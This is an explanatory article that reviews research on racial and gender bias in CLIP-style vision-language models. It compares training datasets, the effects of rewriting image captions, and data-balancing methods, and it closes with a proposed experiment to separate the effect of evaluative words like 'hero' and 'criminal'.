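*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares a small and a large CLIP model trained on OpenAI's 400 million private pairs with models of the same two sizes trained on LAION-400M and on LAION's 2 billion English pairs. In one test, each model matched every face to the closest label from a list of crime-related and non-human terms. In another, it matched every face to the closest word from the communion lists used by Hausladen and colleagues, which include negative words such as "untrustworthy" and "dishonest".

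The table shows results for FairFace. Each rate is the percentage of all faces that received a negative word. The gender gap is the higher of the men's and women's rates divided by the lower, minus 1, so a gap of 0.5 means one rate is 50% higher than the other.

| Training data | Model | Negative communion: rate | Gender gap | Crime: rate | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Small | 62 | 0.04 | 8 | 1.19 |
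| LAION-400M | Small | 16 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.45 |
| LAION-2B | Small | 42 | 0.34 | 5 | 1.07 |
| OpenAI | Large | 55 | 0.15 | 13 | 0.23 |
| LAION-400M | Large | 20 | 0.84 | 3 | 2.18 |
| LAION-2B | Large | 17 | 0.63 | 3 | 2.65 |

The choice of dataset has a large effect on how often a model picks words like "untrustworthy". The small model trained on OpenAI's data picked such a word for 62% of faces, compared with 16% for the small model trained on LAION-400M. The rates for men and women were almost equal with OpenAI's data but differed much more with LAION-400M.

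The gap figures exaggerate some differences because they divide by the lower rate. In the large model trained on OpenAI's data, a crime-label rate of 13% and a gap of 0.23 mean that about 12% of one gender and 14% of the other received a crime label. In the large LAION-2B model, the figures would be about 1% and 5%. The LAION-2B model's gap is eleven times as large, but the difference between men and women is roughly 3 percentage points in both models.

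Al Sahili and colleagues conclude in their abstract that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's reduces gender bias and increases racial bias, but in their results section they call the LAION models more gender-biased. Their figures support the second statement. Across both model sizes, three kinds of word and two sets of photographs, gender gaps were larger with LAION-400M in 8 of 12 comparisons. Racial gaps were larger in 5, smaller in 6 and equal in 1.

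### Does more data make it worse?

Al Sahili and colleagues also compare models trained on 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs. In their figures, 14 of 24 gaps grew with the larger dataset and 10 shrank, although they conclude that it made every measure of bias worse. Gaps grew in 6 of 8 comparisons for crime labels but only 3 of 8 for communion words.

Other tests on the same two datasets also found that some associations worsened. Birhane and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's rate of choosing "human being" for the Chicago faces fell from 18.6% to 9.4%, mostly in favour of "criminal" and "suspicious person". In their later tests, smaller models became less likely to choose "criminal" for most groups. Wolfe and colleagues found that models trained on more data more closely matched people's impressions of who looks trustworthy.

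Ghate and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant effect of dataset size. They estimated a small increase in *d*, 0.062 for each standard deviation in the logarithm of dataset size. The p-value was 0.037, below the common 5% threshold but above the 1% threshold they chose. Size was also hard to separate from source in their regression, because some datasets exist in only one size. They note that an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models had found less gender bias with more data.

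These results can all be correct. A pooled average can stay the same while crime associations get stronger and others get weaker. Forced-choice results can also change while *d* stays the same, because the model labels more faces "criminal" if the score for "human being" falls.

Sarridis and colleagues found that larger and better-selected datasets were associated with less bias, but they measured a different kind of bias. Their 194 models classified celebrities' hair as blond or not blond, and cars as urban or country types. A model can misclassify hair by relying on gender, since few of the blond celebrities are men, and can misclassify cars by relying on the background or a nearby object, such as a cow. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Across all models, this accuracy correlated with dataset size at 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars.

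The table lists their averages next to the scores from Ghate and colleagues, who report one score per dataset family. WebLI is Google's multilingual collection of 10 billion image-text pairs.

| Training data | Pooled association score above CC12M | Hair: worst-group accuracy (%) | Cars: worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | 0.608 | 86.2 | 77.0 |
| DFN-2B | 0.608 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
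| WebLI | 0.387 | 84.7 | 63.2 |
| DataComp-1B | 0.360 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.351 | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| LAION-2B | 0.333 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| LAION-400M | 0.333 | 79.0 | 60.3 |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 41.6 | 47.4 |

DFN-5B belongs to the most biased family by the first measure but is the least biased dataset by the other two, and YFCC15M is at the opposite end of all three. The correlation with dataset size also depends on the range of sizes compared. Part of it comes from very small datasets, where models do badly at everything. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B changed the two accuracies by only 2 or 3 points, in opposite directions.

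The tasks also differ in what a better model can learn. Hair colour is visible, so a model trained on more or cleaner captions can learn to identify it from the hair rather than from the person's gender. A portrait doesn't show whether someone is "criminal" or "trustworthy", so a model that fits its captions more closely will also reproduce the prejudices in them more closely.

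## What rewriting does to the captions themselves

Recaptioning has a model write new captions, whereas filtering only selects among those that publishers have already written. In *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) used recaptioning to recover images that filters discard. They report that existing filters discarded 60% to 90% of the image-text pairs that developers collected. A good photograph could be lost because its text was "Image Not Found".

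### From "local hero" to "a man in uniform"

Suppose a newspaper's website shows a firefighter at a ceremony, with the alt-text "Local hero Tom Reed honoured for river rescue". To recaption the image, a developer gives it to a captioning model with an instruction. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, asked their model for "a detailed caption" and told it to be "as descriptive as possible". They gave it the image but not the alt-text. Such a model might caption the firefighter's photograph "a man in uniform holding a plaque". This caption leaves out the name, the rescue and the word "hero", because the picture doesn't show them.

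Rewriting removes neutral facts in the same way. In examples from Li and colleagues, "Moyie BC railway" became a yellow train travelling beside water, and "Western Kingbird" became a small gray and yellow bird.

More of the original caption can survive if the captioning model receives it along with the image. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) gives the model both, so the model could repeat "local hero". A second model then scores each new paragraph from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the image, and if the score is below 5, the captioning model tries again, up to three times. A strict scorer might give a paragraph containing "hero" a lower score because the image shows no rescue.

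Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), which describes an image generator, comes closest to removing only the verdict. Its captioner receives background information about each image so that it can correctly name public figures, landmarks and events. Its longer captions must be plain and factual, without "subjective interpretations". A longer caption might therefore keep Tom Reed and the river but drop "hero". But the captioner also writes short captions, tags and imitation user prompts, and the paper states the rule against interpretation only for the longer captions.

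Rewriting can also bring back evaluative words that appear in the picture itself. If Tom Reed's plaque reads "For heroism", a captioner that transcribes visible text will put "heroism" back in the caption. Li and colleagues show a belt buckle whose web caption gave only the name of a motorcycle brotherhood, and whose new caption also quotes the engraved words "Blood & Honor".

The last step is to decide how much of the web text to keep. Some developers discard it all. Li and colleagues draw one of the two captions at random each time an image comes up in training, and in many of their CLIP experiments they drew the web caption 80% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested a third method, which keeps the web captions with the highest CLIP scores and replaces the rest with new ones.

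### Recaptioned datasets and current practice

LAION-COCO was an early large example, with 600 million images from LAION-5B. A model called BLIP generated its captions, and CLIP models ranked them. Nguyen and colleagues worked with pools of up to 1.28 billion images. Li and colleagues recaptioned about 1.3 billion images from DataComp and released the result as Recap-DataComp-1B. The new captions are on average almost five times as long as the old ones.

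Recaptioning has since become routine. *FineViT* (2026) replaced all the web captions in its image encoder's training data, and one training stage alone used 1.56 billion recaptioned samples. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an assistant whose developers kept web captions with high CLIP scores and had several large models recaption images that this filter rejected. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for image generators, uses five new captions per image.

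Some developers use several captioning models because a single one biases the text towards its own style. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used four in *MONET*, which presents an open dataset of 103.8 million images, more than 60% of them from LAION and a similar collection called COYO. Recaptioning took about 79% of the project's roughly 175,000 GPU hours. The team also removed 2.4 million images from blocked websites, including well-known stock-photo providers, which may have removed some of the posed portraits with "trustworthy" in their captions.

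Some developers ask for vivid rather than plain language when they rewrite captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes model-written captions for Facebook and Instagram videos. About 3% contained repetition, so the developers had a small language model rewrite those. One prompt asked it to describe the video "vividly" in under thirty words.

### Words that rewriting adds

A captioner that produces rich descriptions can add evaluations that no publisher wrote. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared short human captions with three kinds of machine-enriched captions for the same photographs in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*. One human caption reads "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk." The version enriched in the style of the ShareGPT4V dataset describes her savouring her food in a "cozy kitchen" and includes speculation about a family meal.

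The researchers also trained a classifier to guess from a caption whether the person pictured was a man or a woman. The gender-clue score below measures how much better the classifier did with the enriched captions than with the human ones. The human captions score zero in three columns because they are the baseline.

| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Gender-clue score | Wrong gender (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) |
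|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 2.5 | 20.7 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry more gender bias. Part of the increase may be harmless, since a longer caption offers more clues about gender even if it is accurate. For example, a correct mention of a necktie would help the classifier guess "man".

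Their results on omissions are harder to dismiss. They checked how often captions mention an object that is in the picture. ShareGPT4V captions were much more likely to mention a handbag if the picture showed a man, while human captions showed almost no difference. Such uneven omissions bias the captions as a whole even when every caption is true.

The human captions in this comparison came from COCO, a dataset whose annotators were asked to describe the pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that rewriting makes web text worse. Hirota and colleagues left out web datasets because their captions are of lower quality. An enriched caption could be more stereotyped than a COCO caption but less stereotyped than the alt-text it replaces.

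### Crime words in "objective" captions

Girrbach and colleagues provide a closer comparison with alt-text. Besides counting words in LAION-400M's web captions, they had the model InternVL3-8B write a new description of each of the roughly 200 million people they had detected. They drew a red frame around one person at a time and asked the model to use "plain, objective and scientific language" and avoid subjective or emotional descriptions.

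The way they chose a captioner also favoured restrained captions. They compared four models on 500 framed people and had GPT-5.1 pick the better of each pair of captions. They told it to count moral judgments, occupations and life stories as errors unless something visible supported them. InternVL3-8B won most often.

Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the new captions for each group contained any of the 63 crime words. Across 200 million captions, that is still between 200,000 and 600,000 captions. The rate was nearly three times as high for men as for women, and twice as high for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White.

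Both gaps are narrower than in the alt-text, where crime words were roughly four to five times as common for men as for women and 3.9 times as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people. Measured by CLIP's ideal score, the ethnic gap shrank by about half, from a cosine difference of 0.014 to 0.007. The comparison is rough because the alt-text counts were for whole images, while the new counts are for individual people, and a description of one framed person leaves out much that would appear in a headline.

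Tone changed in a similar way. The new captions scored as more positive on average than the alt-text, but scores were still lower for men than for women and lower for Middle Eastern people than for White people. White and Black people had about the same average. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the general rise to longer captions, which have more room for positive words, and to the captioning model's training, which was meant to make it safe and helpful. The extra positive words can raise the tone score without making a caption more respectful. For instance, one printed example, supposedly free of subjective language, describes a person in a "vibrant green dress".

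The remaining gaps could come from the pictures or from the captioner. Girrbach and colleagues write that the two are hard to separate because pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict. Some crime words also have innocent meanings or appear as writing in the image. The list of crime words includes "assault", so an accurate description of a soldier with an assault rifle would count as a match. Objective language doesn't prevent such matches, and they could also produce part of the gender gap, since the soldiers in these pictures are probably mostly men.

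The face-editing method of Chen, Huang and colleagues could be used to test the two explanations separately. If a captioner wrote "suspect" for one version of a photograph and "man" for another that differed only in the man's apparent race, the rest of the picture could not explain the change in wording.

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the captions are safe overall because crime words are rare and the tone is positive. That is reasonable if the concern is how often someone will read an offensive caption. But the rate of crime words is much weaker evidence about which words a model trained on the captions would learn to associate with which people.

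### The arithmetic of removal

In a hypothetical dataset, 2,000 captions contain "criminal" and 400 of them accompany pictures of one group. The group appears in 10% of all images but in 20% of those whose captions contain the word, so the co-occurrence ratio is 2. The table shows what happens when rewriting deletes the word at different rates.

| Deleted for the group | Deleted for everyone else | Uses left: group | Uses left: everyone else | Group's share | Ratio |
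|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 40 | 160 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 95% | 40 | 80 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 90% | 20 | 160 | 11% | 1.1 |

If rewriting deletes 90% of the uses regardless of who is shown, the word becomes ten times rarer and its ratio with the group stays the same. The ratio changes only if the deletion rate differs between groups. Writing *r* for the old ratio, *k* for the share of uses that survive on the group's pictures and *K* for the share that survives overall, the new ratio is

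$$r' = r \times \frac{k}{K}$$

In the third row, most of the "criminal" captions are gone, but 10% of the group's uses survive compared with 6% of all uses, so the ratio rises from 2 to 3.3.

Deleting a word at the same rate for every group therefore affects wording and association differently. A captioning model trained on the rewritten text learns how often to use each word, so it would write "criminal" about a tenth as often. CLIP's ideal score depends on the ratio, so CLIP would still place the group's pictures closer to the word by the same amount. Random mixing, as Li and colleagues do it, has the same limit. If the new captions never contain "hero" and training uses the web caption 80% of the time, the word loses 20% of its uses for every group.

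A real model may not match the ideal score when a word becomes rare. That may be why only the largest dataset produced human-like scores for "trustworthy" in the tests by Wolfe and colleagues. Deleting 90% of a word's uses might weaken an association by leaving too few examples to learn from. A larger dataset with the same ratio could then restore it.

Deletion can also differ between groups without the captioner considering anyone's gender or race. In the earlier invented example, 700 of the 1,000 "hero" captions came from superhero films and 300 from news about rescues. If a captioner recognises the costume in half of the film pictures and writes "hero", but never writes it for a rescue, only film pictures keep the word. Men's share of the "hero" pictures then rises from 74% to 80%, and their ratio from 1.37 to 1.48.

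The same could happen with "criminal". A captioner that works from the image alone may use the word for a police photograph or a prison uniform and drop it for a fraudster in a suit. The effect on each group would depend on which of these kinds of pictures its members appear in. None of these recaptioning papers reports how often "hero" or "trustworthy" remains in the rewritten captions, for any group.

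### Captioners that learned from web captions

The models that write the new captions mostly learned from the old ones. BLIP and its successor BLIP2 trained on 129 million image-caption pairs from the web, some of them from LAION-400M, and on captions that BLIP had written. Li and colleagues built their captioner with a CLIP image encoder, which they left unchanged. They trained the layers connecting it to the language model on pairs from LAION and two other web collections. The images they recaptioned had also passed a CLIP filter. If the encoder places a face close to "criminal", the captioner starts from that representation, even if its instructions prevent it from writing the word.

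*Z-Image* warns that training on the output of other companies' models risks a "closed feedback loop" in which errors build up and data become more alike. Its developers have people and AI systems check samples of their captioner's output. Human experts correct the captions that fail, and the developers retrain the captioner on the corrected text. This adds judgments that don't come from web captions, but it can remove a prejudice only if the people checking notice it.

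Aubin and colleagues use several captioners, which reduces the influence of any one model's style but would not remove an association that all the captioners had learned from similar web data. The researchers acknowledge that stylistic biases remain.

The scores that developers use to choose between captions raise the same problem. When Nguyen and colleagues keep the web captions with the highest CLIP scores, which words are lost depends on associations that CLIP has already learned. As with ordinary filtering, a word that scores slightly higher on one group's pictures would become more common in the web captions kept for those pictures.

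Scoring models can also give very different results. Li and colleagues compared old and new captions using two scorers. Standard CLIP gave 50.43 to the old captions and 49.57 to the new ones, while LongCLIP, a version adapted to longer text, gave 10.09 and 89.91. One reason is that standard CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens. Aubin and colleagues found that standard CLIP's scores for long captions agreed poorly with human preferences.

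Value-laden wording can change a caption's image-text score even when the picture stays the same. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) added one adjective to plain captions of single-object photographs, changing "There is a bed" to "There is an African bed", for example. They scored the captions with CLIPScore, a common measure based on CLIP's cosine similarity. "African" lowered the score by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%, though nothing in the pictures made one adjective more accurate than another. In a check on 480 pairs covering all their changes to images and captions, most human raters had no preference in 96.6% of cases.

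A 7% drop in cosine similarity can determine whether a caption passes a dataset's filter. A caption with a similarity of 0.30 would fall to about 0.28, LAION-5B's cut-off.

The researchers then drew a line in CLIP's text space from clearly negative to clearly positive adjectives. Adjectives nearer the negative end tended to lower the score more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. A scorer like this could favour flattering captions over unflattering ones, which would make a dataset's tone more positive without making its captions more accurate. There were exceptions that most sellers would not expect, as "expensive" lowered the score by about 6% and "cheap" raised it by 2%.

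The effect also appears in human-written captions and with a scorer other than CLIP. Among human-written captions that already contained such words, versions with "African" scored about 5% lower than matched versions with "American" or "European". A scorer built on GPT-5 ranked the cultural adjectives in the same order as CLIPScore, but with smaller differences. These tests mostly concern cultural and economic words applied to objects, so they don't show how a scorer would treat "hero" in a caption for a picture of a man compared with a picture of a woman.

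A stable score, however, doesn't mean that captions are free of bias. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested six models by giving them example captions to imitate and varying the gender of the people in the examples. Gender bias in the models' own captions changed substantially, but their average CLIPScores, which lay between 25 and 35, changed by at most 0.67. The difference between the scores for pictures of men and pictures of women also stayed near zero.

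Agarwal, Patel and colleagues propose a correction that measures how much a score moves under harmless changes and subtracts part of that movement. It reduced the typical shift caused by cultural adjectives from about 3.4% to 2.2%. The correction works only for kinds of wording that someone has thought to test, and a developer who wanted to protect "hero" or "trustworthy" would first have to decide which changes to those words are harmless.

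## Training experiments with rewritten or rebalanced captions

Rewritten captions may be plainer than the alt-text they replace, but researchers have to train a model on them to find out whether it learns anything different. They have run such experiments since at least 2019. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or gender bias, and none seems to have tested the words "hero", "criminal" or "trustworthy".

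Some cleaning projects stop before training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) removed 7,531 of the 558,000 image-text pairs in LLaVA's pretraining data. They removed most of these because an image detector had flagged the picture; a text classifier flagged only 892 captions. They published the cleaned dataset but left tests of a model trained on it to later work.

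### Synthetic captions in place of alt-text

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on alt-text, on captions written by BLIP2, and on mixtures of the two. For each pool of images, they fixed the model's design and the number of examples it processed during training, so that only the data differed. The table shows results for the pool of 128 million images. Retrieval means finding the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption, on the first attempt.

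| Training captions | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over 38 tasks (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alt-text | 17.6 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| Best-matching 30% of alt-text | 27.3 | 32.8 | 19.7 |
| All synthetic | 28.1 | 35.7 | 41.7 |
| Best 30% of alt-text, plus well-matched synthetic captions for other images | 31.7 | 36.8 | 38.0 |

With 1.28 billion images, synthetic captions lost their advantage on ImageNet, where filtered alt-text reached 57.8% and filtered synthetic captions 52.6%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because BLIP2's captions are less varied than web text, a gap that widens as the dataset grows. Low variety also matters for evaluative words, because a model can't learn which images go with "trustworthy" from captions that never use the word.

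### A weaker default to "man"

An appendix to the same paper reports how accurately three of the models distinguish men from women in FairFace. The table shows the percentage of faces labelled correctly for three of the seven racial groups.

| Faces | Alt-text | Synthetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 88.8 | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| White women | 47.1 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| Black men | 93.0 | 87.2 | 90.5 |
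| Black women | 20.3 | 36.9 | 32.9 |
| East Asian men | 81.3 | 64.0 | 65.3 |
| East Asian women | 56.8 | 78.4 | 81.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a large improvement for women and a narrower gap between the sexes. But training on synthetic captions shifted the point at which the model switches between "man" and "woman", and hardly improved its ability to tell White men from White women. Given equal numbers of each, the alt-text model would answer "man" for 71% of the faces and the synthetic-caption model for 51%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random White man would score closer to "man" than a random White woman about 79% of the time with the alt-text model and 80% with the synthetic-caption model.

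The shift was uneven across racial groups. The synthetic-caption model still labelled 63% of Black women as men, while it labelled East Asian faces "woman" more often than "man".

One possible reason for the original default is that alt-text often uses "women" for products. For example, a random sample of pairs that the researchers printed includes the alt-text "Women long sleeve t shirt 2015" with a picture that shows only a loading logo. BLIP2's caption describes the logo, and BLIP2 tends to use "woman" only for pictures of women.

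None of this shows how the model would apply "criminal" or "trustworthy". "Man" and "woman" both name something that is usually visible, and the balance between them can change without changing how close any face is to "criminal". If the model has to choose one label, a lower score for "man" could even make it label more men "criminal".

The two training sets also probably held different images. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the pairs separately for each kind of caption and kept the top 30%, and they acknowledge that the two models may not have trained on the same images as a result. If the two rankings were unrelated, only about 30% of the images in one set would appear in the other. Filtering alt-text this way can favour images of men, so some of the change in the gender results could come from the images rather than the captions.

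The researchers trained a model that avoids this problem. They took the images with the best-matching alt-text and replaced only the captions. Retrieval improved by more than half, and the average over 38 tasks rose from 32.8% to 34.6%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%. They did not report gender or race results for this model.

### Captioners trained on richer captions

Caption style also affects models that write captions. Hirota and colleagues started with a BLIP captioner already trained on web data and further trained separate copies on four sets of captions for the same COCO photographs. Each copy then described new photographs. The table compares the training captions with the captioners' output. Human captions have a gender-clue score of zero. The omission gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often captions mention an object in pictures of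 men and in pictures of women.

| Training captions | Gender-clue score: training | Gender-clue score: output | Omission gap: training | Omission gap: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| CapsFusion | 1.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 14.3 | 17.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 17.4 | 14.3 | 24.9 | 30.5 |

They conclude that captioners inherit the bias of their training captions and usually amplify it. All four omission gaps grew, which supports this. The gender-clue scores are harder to interpret because even the captioner trained on human captions scored 5.5, which could reflect its own mistakes or what BLIP had learned from the web. The captioner trained on ShareGPT4V captions scored 8.8 points higher than that one, about half of the 17.4-point difference between the two sets of training captions. For FuseCap, about four-fifths of the difference carried over.

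The baseline was again COCO's careful human captions, and a captioner trained on alt-text might have scored worse than any of the four. The researchers tested only what the captioners wrote, so the results don't measure the captioners' judgments.

### Neutral rewrites

An older approach is to remove gender from captions altogether. Bhargava and Forsyth (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, replaced male and female words with neutral ones and trained a captioner on the result. They reasoned that if a captioner never names a gender, a guess about gender can't influence the rest of the sentence. They also pointed out that this can put the captioner at a disadvantage in evaluation. The test captions have the same bias as the training captions, so a captioner that relies on stereotypes can match them better and score higher.

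Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, also looked at what happens after training, when developers adapt a model to a task. They gave trained models of three designs (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP) one more pass through a set of captions. During that pass, the share of captions with gender-neutral wording rose from 15% to 100%, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". As a control, they gave the original models an extra pass with no neutral captions.

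The models' wording changed. When the researchers hid the word for the person in a caption, one LXMERT model filled in a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from 20% before.

When the researchers then adapted the models to question answering and image retrieval, the neutral captions had no consistent effect on how much the models exaggerated gender patterns in the data. On one set of questions, the exaggeration fell in an ALBEF model and rose in BLIP. When the search text did not state a gender, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, with or without training on the neutral captions. Much of that imbalance may come from the image collection, which had 345 pictures labelled male and 207 labelled female.

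Differences in accuracy between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender mostly shrank, with little loss of overall accuracy. But the researchers ran most of these comparisons only once and warn that results can vary considerably between runs.

This experiment comes closest to separating a change in wording from a change in what a model does, but it doesn't change the value-laden words in the captions. If "a heroic woman" becomes "a heroic person", the picture beside the caption still shows a woman, and the co-occurrence ratio between pictured women and "heroic" stays the same.

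*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested two ways of removing offensive content from the training data of small text-only language models. The data contained about 100 million words, and 3.39% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. In one version, a large language model rewrote those sentences politely while keeping their meaning. In another, the researchers deleted them. They measured bias by how often the trained model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype.

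Rewriting reduced bias surprisingly little, while deletion reduced it significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect, so the improvement did not come simply from having less text. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own style and biases to the data. Rewriting could also have had little effect because the model was told to keep the meaning, and a claim that some group is dishonest remains the same claim in polite language.

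Repeated training on synthetic text may worsen bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text based on a set of biographies. Differences between demographic groups grew even as a standard measure of language quality improved, and they grew most when models trained on their own output. Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same risk for captions, because a captioner passes its biases on to the next model. A developer who tracked only general performance could miss such bias.

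### Balancing the data

Balancing leaves each caption as it is and changes which image-caption pairs the model trains on. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models to test how well this works. They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a model's preference for one gender across pictures in general, such as photographs of cars. Association bias is a difference in how strongly a model links men and women to a label, here an occupation.

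Their algorithm starts from labels for gender and occupation, which programs infer from each image and its text. It then gives every pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that pair. Let *s* be 1 if the pair is about a man and 0 otherwise, let *π* be the share of such pairs that the developer wants, and let *y* be 1 if the pair mentions a certain occupation. The weights should satisfy two conditions on average over the dataset:

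$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\approx 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\approx 0$$

The left-hand condition brings men's share of the whole dataset to the target, and the right-hand condition does the same for the pairs about that occupation. The algorithm otherwise keeps the weights as equal as possible. In these experiments it discarded only about 10% of the data.

Suppose men make up half of a dataset of people but 800 of its 1,000 pilots. Keeping every picture of a female pilot and a quarter of the pictures of male pilots leaves 200 of each. The co-occurrence ratio between men and "pilot" falls from 1.6 to 1.0, and CLIP's ideal score then favours neither gender for the word. Balancing of this kind changes the ratio only for words on the developer's list. Rewriting captions may also change such ratios, but unintentionally.

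Balancing the data reduced both biases, but at different rates. Each CLIP model was trained on a billion pairs from WebLI, and the researchers switched some models between original and balanced data partway through. Representation bias, such as a preference for "man" on pictures of cars, depended heavily on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias, such as the link between men and pilots, changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether early or late. A short final round of balanced training could therefore remove most of a model's representation bias but leave much of its association bias.

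The default to "man" in the FairFace results resembles representation bias, which is easier to change than association bias. A link between one group and "criminal" is an association bias, so a quick improvement in the default to "man" gives little reason to expect a quick improvement in that link.

The researchers also tried balancing gender against related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase". They reasoned that a model might link pilots to men through machines, even if gender was balanced for pilots themselves. This reduced representation bias further but worked less well for associations with occupations, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

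The researchers also trained two models of a related design, SigLIP, on data that another model had filtered for quality, and balanced the data for only one of them. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gap on the FairFace photographs, the unbalanced model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the balanced model 65%, where 50% would mean no preference. On two other collections of photographs, the largest gap between the genders fell with balancing, from 38 to 34 percentage points on one and from 28 to 21 on the other.

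This is evidence that changing the data can change judgments as well as words. But most of the gap remained, and the test covered occupations the researchers had deliberately balanced.

Developers have since used balancing in a released model. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), the original SigLIP matched more than 85% of random images with "men" rather than "women", while a SigLIP 2 model of the same size was about 7 percentage points from an even split. These figures also measure representation bias. The developers changed other parts of the data too, including the mix of languages, so balancing may not account for all of the improvement.

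Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) explain in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* why balancing leaves bias behind. A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women with dogs, with pizza and with couches, while pictures that contain all three still mostly show men. Colours can also differ by gender, as can the distances between people and objects, and nobody labels these. When they balanced COCO by repeating pictures from the rarer combinations, the gender-clue score fell from 4.7 to 3.0 for one captioner and from 4.7 to 1.6 for another, but rose from 2.2 to 3.5 for a third.

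They instead change the person in the picture. An image generator makes 30 versions of the scene with a man and 30 with a woman. A program then keeps the version from each set that best fits the caption and preserves the objects and colours of the original. Training only on these pictures lowered the three scores to 2.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

For evaluative words, this method has an advantage over balancing because nobody has to list the words. If every caption appears equally often with a man and with a woman, the co-occurrence ratio is 1 for "hero" and for every other word that doesn't itself indicate gender. The generator could still introduce a bias, for example by giving the women broader smiles. The researchers tested the method on object recognition and captioning, not on judgments of character.

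### The missing trial

Each of these experiments either changed something else along with the verdicts or left the verdicts unchanged. A trial to isolate the effect of the verdicts would pair the same images with three sets of captions. For the invented photograph of the firefighter Tom Reed, the captions might read as follows.

| Version | Caption |
|---|---|
| Alt-text | Local hero Tom Reed honoured for river rescue |
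| Neutral rewrite | A man in uniform holds a plaque at a ceremony |
| Verdict-preserving rewrite | A man in uniform, a local hero, holds a plaque at a ceremony |

The two rewrites would give models training data that differs only in the verdict. Comparing the verdict-preserving rewrite with the alt-text would show the effect of cleaner description alone. The researchers would have to choose the images before rewriting and not filter them again afterwards, or they would repeat the problem with the FairFace comparison. They would also have to count the verdicts that remain in each group's neutral captions, because leaving more in some groups' captions than in others' could strengthen an association.

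Researchers could measure associations by comparing each face's similarity to "trustworthy" and to "devious", using several phrasings of each. The model trained on neutral captions would have seen few or no pictures captioned with these words, so its scores could be close to arbitrary, and a small gap between groups might show only that it hasn't learned the word. A second measure could use the image encoder alone. Wolfe and colleagues fitted a direction in an image model's embeddings to human ratings of faces. The same method would show whether each new image encoder still separates the faces that people find trustworthy from the rest.

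To test judgments, the researchers could build one assistant on each image encoder, using the same language model and the same further training. They would show each assistant pairs of photographs that differ only in features related to race or gender, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, and ask which applicant to interview or which shopper to watch. To test wording, they would have the same assistants describe each photograph and would then count the evaluative words used for each group.

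If neutral captions changed the assistants' descriptions but not their choices, rewriting would have changed only the wording. If the choices became more even with neutral captions but not with rewritten captions that kept the verdicts, the verdicts in alt-text would be part of the cause. If both kinds of caption helped equally, the improvement would probably come from the plainer description. Some bias might remain in every version because the language model has its own associations about people, so the differences between the assistants would be more informative than any single score.

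The trial would need a lot of data, because Wolfe and colleagues found almost no human-like impressions of trustworthiness in models trained on 80 million or even 400 million pairs. In a small trial, models trained on the three versions might look equally fair because none had learned the word. Training a model on Nguyen and colleagues' pool of 128 million images takes only 40 hours on one A100 chip. With 1.28 billion images, each model takes 960 hours, and captioning the images once with BLIP2 takes 4,740. Training three models per version would bring the total to about 13,400 hours, and a captioner that also reads the alt-text would probably add to that. By comparison, OpenAI's best CLIP model took about 86,000 GPU hours.

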